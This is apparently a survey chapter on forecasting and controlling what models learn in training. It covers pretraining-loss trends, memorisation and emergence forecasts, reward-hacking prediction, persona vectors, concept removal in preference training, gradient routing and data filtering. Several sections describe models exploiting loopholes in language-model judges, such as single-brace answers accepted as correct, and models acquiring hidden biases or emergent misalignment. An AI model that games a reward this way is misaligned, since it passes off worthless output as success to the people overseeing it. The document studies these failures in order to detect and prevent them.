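A scaling law also assumes that the small runs and the large one use the same recipe. Recent data from OpenAI show how much a forecast can depend on this assumption. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

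Extending the old line by nine months from February would have given a further fall of about 0.017, while the new line gives 0.117. These falls correspond to increases of about 2% and 12% in the probability a model assigns to a typical correct token.

This record plots loss by date, so the break does not refute any scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. But if computation grows at a steady rate and the scaling law stays the same, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last. A steeper fall means that computation grew faster, the training recipe improved or the measurement changed.

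gw (2026), a pseudonymous forum commenter, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that computation and the recipe both changed. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and much more computation within a few months. The commenter offers this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain.

The measurement may also explain part of the pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits a file into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 11%, even if the model predicts the whole file equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the new tokenizer could have hidden some of the earlier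 progress.

The size of the break also depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, gives METR's range as four to ten times. It also reports that two indexes of model capability show no matching break. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which would affect the capability indexes but not the pretraining loss.

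### Forecasting a single behaviour

In 2023, Biderman and another group of co-workers tried to predict which sequences a large model would memorise without training it to the end. They made forecasts from fully trained smaller models and from early checkpoints of the large model, and the early checkpoints worked better. These checkpoints are available only after the large run has begun, so their predictions serve as warnings during training.

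Missing a memorised sequence is worse than raising a false alarm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that after a miss, developers train a full model that leaks the sequence, whereas after a false alarm they only discard a cheap trial run. The most important measure is therefore recall, the share of memorised sequences that the forecast catches. Suppose a model will memorise 1,000 sequences and the forecast flags 600, of which 540 are correct. Then 90% of the flags are correct, but recall is only 54% because the forecast misses 460 sequences.

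Biderman and colleagues judged their own method insufficient and still list the question as open. One difficulty is that memorisation changes late in training. They cite evidence that it rises sharply at the end, and that a model gradually forgets earlier text unless that text appears again.

Forecasting a new ability is harder when every small model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, deal with this by fine-tuning small models on the task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. For each amount of fine-tuning data, they fit a curve that is flat and then rises:

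score = B + A × max(0, E − L)

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the emergence point, the loss below which the score begins to rise. The next step is to fit an emergence law, which describes how E shifts with the amount of data, and extend it to the very small amounts that correspond to a few examples in the prompt. The numbers in this table are invented.

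| Fine-tuning examples | Emergence point |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| 10 (extrapolated) | 2.3 |

Suppose the best model so far has a loss of 2.34, like the 100-unit run in the scaling-law example, and shows the ability after fine-tuning on 100 examples but not after 10. On the same scaling curve, reaching a loss of 2.3 takes about 195 units, so the ability should appear when computation roughly doubles. The survey reports that emergence laws fitted only to small models could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

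The method forecasts an ability before the large run begins, using only losses and test scores. It works only if the emergence point keeps shifting in the same way below the smallest amount of data tested.

Researchers can also forecast rare behaviour in a finished model. The survey describes work by Jones and co-workers, who took a small sample of queries and looked at those most likely to produce harmful responses, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probabilities of a harmful response grew predictably with the number of queries, so the team could extrapolate the risk to as many as a thousand times more queries. Such a forecast can inform the decision to release a model, but it comes too late to change the training run.

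### Warnings of reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly without doing what people wanted, may not show up at all in the usual training curves. During reinforcement learning, engineers typically watch the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that both can look normal while the quality of the answers falls, because the model has learned to exploit the reward itself.

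*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a case where one language model graded another's reasoning. Accuracy rose, then fell sharply while the reward kept increasing. Stopping training early, based on accuracy on separate test questions, could avoid the collapse. Including the true answers for 1% of the prompts also prevented it. Both remedies require some questions with known answers but no measurements of the model's internals.

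Abahana and co-workers (2026), whose results appear in the survey, tried to predict reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They sorted the changes between successive checkpoints into four kinds of failure, including reward hacking, in which the reward rises while quality falls, and collapse, in which both fall. They fitted a predictor to three kinds of diagnostic: the reward model's uncertainty, the diversity of the outputs and how far the model being trained had drifted from its starting point. It predicted future reward hacking with a ROC-AUC of 0.82.

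A ROC-AUC of 0.82 means that, given one checkpoint that precedes reward hacking and one that does not, the predictor gives the first a higher risk score 82% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. But a predictor this good can still raise many false alarms when hacking is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 checkpoints precede reward hacking. At a threshold where the predictor catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 22% of the rest, a typical trade-off at this score, it would give 35 correct warnings and 209 false ones. This accuracy justifies inspecting the flagged checkpoints, but not stopping the run automatically.

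Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw a model would exploit first, and recorded their predictions before training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems using GRPO, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated its exposure:

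exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that occurs in 4% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 6 rewards per step. One that occurs in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2. The model should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge when it occurs.

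In the 12 main runs where the model came to exploit a pattern, the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern the judge accepted most often would have been right in only 6 of those runs. The researchers then recorded predictions for ten more runs. The predictions were right in three of the four runs where the researchers blocked one pattern, and in all six where they had planted only two patterns. In those nine runs, exploitation also began within the predicted range of steps. Measuring how often the starting model produced each pattern took 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run.

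However, the starting model almost never produced these patterns on its own, so the researchers had to plant them in its fine-tuning data. Exposure also predicts only which pattern the model exploits first. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern later replaced it. Within these limits, the experiment did make a forecast, and it used only the outputs of the model and the judge.

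### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and co-workers introduced in 2025, are an attempt to use internal measurements for forecasts and warnings during fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The method has four parts, beginning with a plain-language description of the trait:

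1. Extraction: a program prompts the model to answer the same questions with and without the trait. Subtracting the average activations of the second set of answers from those of the first gives the vector.
2. Monitoring: at each checkpoint, the researchers project the model's average activations onto the vector. A growing projection suggests that the model is acquiring the trait.
3. Screening: before fine-tuning, they project the activations for the training examples onto the vector. Examples or whole datasets with unusually high projections may teach the trait.
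4. Steering: during fine-tuning, they add the vector to the model's activations, then remove it once training ends.

Suppose the trait's vector is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the model's average activation moves from (1, 2) to (2, 3) during fine-tuning. The activation's projection onto the vector rises from 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 to 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6, a drift of 1.4 towards the trait.

Steering a model towards an unwanted trait during training can prevent it from learning that trait. In the example, the training data favour answers that go with a projection of 3.6. If the researchers add 1.4 times the vector during training, the model already has that projection, so training changes the weights much less in that direction. When they remove the vector, the projection returns to about 2.2.

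According to the survey, both intended and unintended changes in a model's personality during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the relevant vector. Projections of the training data flagged individual examples and whole datasets that would induce a trait. Steering limited how much of the trait the models acquired. Other studies in the survey found that related internal features predict emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general.

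Screening runs each example through the model once without computing gradients, which takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train on it once. Extracting a vector takes only a set of prompts and responses. The larger limitation is that someone has to name a trait before its vector can be extracted, so screening will miss traits that nobody has thought to describe.

### Choosing what preference training teaches

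Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the preference data, so users do not have to name the traits in advance. They run the preferred and rejected answers through a sparse autoencoder and test which features are significantly more active in one group than the other. This gives users a list of concepts the data might teach, which they can inspect before training.

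Their method for changing the outcome relies on a standard result about preference training. If training maximises a reward r while penalising departures from the starting model π₀, the best possible model is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and equally helpful, but one is more cheerful and its reward is 0.2 higher for that reason alone. With β = 0.1, the trained model should prefer the cheerful answer by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the user subtracts 0.2 from the reward of the cheerful answer, the two remain equally likely.

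The researchers call this "explaining away" a concept and compare four ways to do it. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward, as in the example. Activation steering adds the concept's direction during training, like steering with a persona vector. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the concept, so training can tie cheerful answers to that instruction instead of making the model cheerful everywhere. Data filtering removes or downweights the examples or tokens that express the concept.

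To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence in the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. They altered the answers to 5% of the prompts in supervised fine-tuning. For another 5% of the prompts in DPO, they used new pairs of answers in which the preferred one showed the trait. This was enough for the model to learn each trait. All four methods substantially reduced the traits compared with DPO alone, though filtering tokens was less reliable for broad traits, which are spread over a whole answer.

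This experiment tests the removal of known traits better than the search for unknown ones, because the researchers planted the traits and extracted their directions from a separate dataset. They also applied the search to Dolci, a public preference dataset, and found that training on it made a model easier to trick into harmful answers than it had been after supervised fine-tuning alone. Their interventions could reduce such side effects and strengthen wanted behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

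The calculation assumes that the concepts in the reward are statistically independent. If cheerful answers also tended to be more accurate, subtracting a score for cheerfulness could remove part of the reward for accuracy. The list of concepts may also depend on the autoencoder's random seed, as individual features do.

### Routing gradients and filtering data

The methods so far try to prevent a model from learning something. Gradient routing, which Cloud and co-workers introduced in 2024, lets the model learn it but controls where the knowledge is stored. For each training example x, the update to weight i becomes

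Δθᵢ = −η mᵢ(x) ∂ℓ(x)/∂θᵢ

where mᵢ(x) is 1 if that weight may learn from the example and 0 if it may not. To isolate knowledge about a dangerous subject, researchers could let examples on that subject update only a chosen part of the network, then delete that part after training.

A network whose output is a + b shows the effect of gradient routing. Suppose both weights start at zero and the target is 6. Ordinary training raises both to 3, so deleting b leaves half of what the network learned. If only b is updated on this example, b becomes 6, and deleting it removes everything the network learned. The separation is less clean in real networks, because any relevant example that lacks a label updates the other weights as usual. Gradient routing doesn't make a model safer unless someone later removes or disables the chosen part.

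A simpler approach, which needs no measurement of the model's internals, is to filter the subject out of the pretraining data. In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and co-workers removed text related to biological hazards and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The survey reports that these models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and that later fine-tuning could not easily bring it out. In contrast, attempts to make a finished model unlearn something may suppress the behaviour but leave the knowledge in place.

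Both approaches require someone to find the relevant data. Routing keeps the ability in the model until someone deletes the chosen part, so a developer could keep one version that has the ability and release another that lacks it. Filtering produces only the version that lacks it, and removing a whole document also removes any harmless material it contains. Rathi and Radford (2026) reduced this loss by filtering individual tokens. They used sparse autoencoders to label tokens and trained efficient classifiers on those labels, so an internal measurement helped with filtering too. Token filtering did less damage to wanted abilities than document filtering, and it became more effective as models grew, across a hundredfold range of sizes.

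Removing data can also affect what a model learns from the data that remain. The survey cites work by Borkar and co-workers in which deleting some people's personal information could increase memorisation of other people's. Adding one person's information amplified memorisation of other people's by about 7.5 times. A trait can even pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. In experiments on subliminal learning, a student model picked up a hidden bias from a teacher model by training on sequences of numbers, which a filter for text about the bias would not catch.

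The order of the data may also matter. Bruijns et al. (2026) trained models on one task before another, with unequal amounts of data for the two. The models stored the tasks in separable circuits, and later fine-tuning could then teach a model to refuse one task more selectively.

### Warnings chosen with hindsight

According to the survey, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of changes in behaviour comes from training runs that had already finished, as with the progress measures for grokking. The survey adds that nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

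A measure chosen after an ability has appeared can look more useful than it is. If researchers track 1,000 features and 5% of them happen to rise shortly before the ability appears, they can choose from 50 apparent precursors, even if none is related to the ability. They may also never examine the runs where the same feature rose and no ability followed, which would show how often the warning is false.

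Some mechanisms form early enough to be useful. BERT's syntactic attention structure appeared before its grammar improved, and the survey cites a study in which circuits for recalling facts formed before the model acquired the facts. To show that such a mechanism gives a usable warning, researchers would need to choose the measure and its threshold in advance, apply them to new runs with several random seeds, and count the misses and false alarms.

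Lyu and colleagues did most of this for reward hacking, so their experiment is a partial exception. They measured how often a model and its judge made particular mistakes, but did not look for a mechanism inside either one.

### Monitoring and correcting a run

To use a warning, a laboratory has to decide in advance what it will do about one. The survey proposes a loop with four steps, illustrated here with a persona vector for sycophancy:

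1. Monitor: measure the projection at every checkpoint.
2. Set a range: decide before training how far the projection may rise, and what to do if it rises further.
3. Intervene: return to the last acceptable checkpoint, remove the training examples with the highest projections and resume.
4. Re-evaluate: check that the model has not become sycophantic, and keep checking as training continues.

The range is hard to set because a long run has many chances for a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, a run with 154 checkpoints has a 79% chance of at least one. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar, which lowers the real figure, but tracking dozens of traits would raise it again.

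Re-evaluation should use a different measurement from the one that triggered the intervention, because filtering by projection tends to lower the projection whether or not the model's behaviour improves. Similarly, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse. For sycophancy, the laboratory could test whether the model changes a correct answer when a user objects to it.

The survey found no published system that runs the whole loop of measuring, forecasting and intervening at scale. Persona vectors come close, since researchers have used them to monitor, screen and steer, but only in fine-tuning. In the work on meta-evaluation, early stopping would connect a measurement to an action, but the measurement is ordinary test accuracy and the only action is to stop training. The Pythia experiment that reduced gender bias changed the data late in pretraining, but researchers had planned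 the change in advance rather than making it in response to a warning.

Pachocki has proposed something similar for the whole industry. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. Kaplan supports the search for shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.
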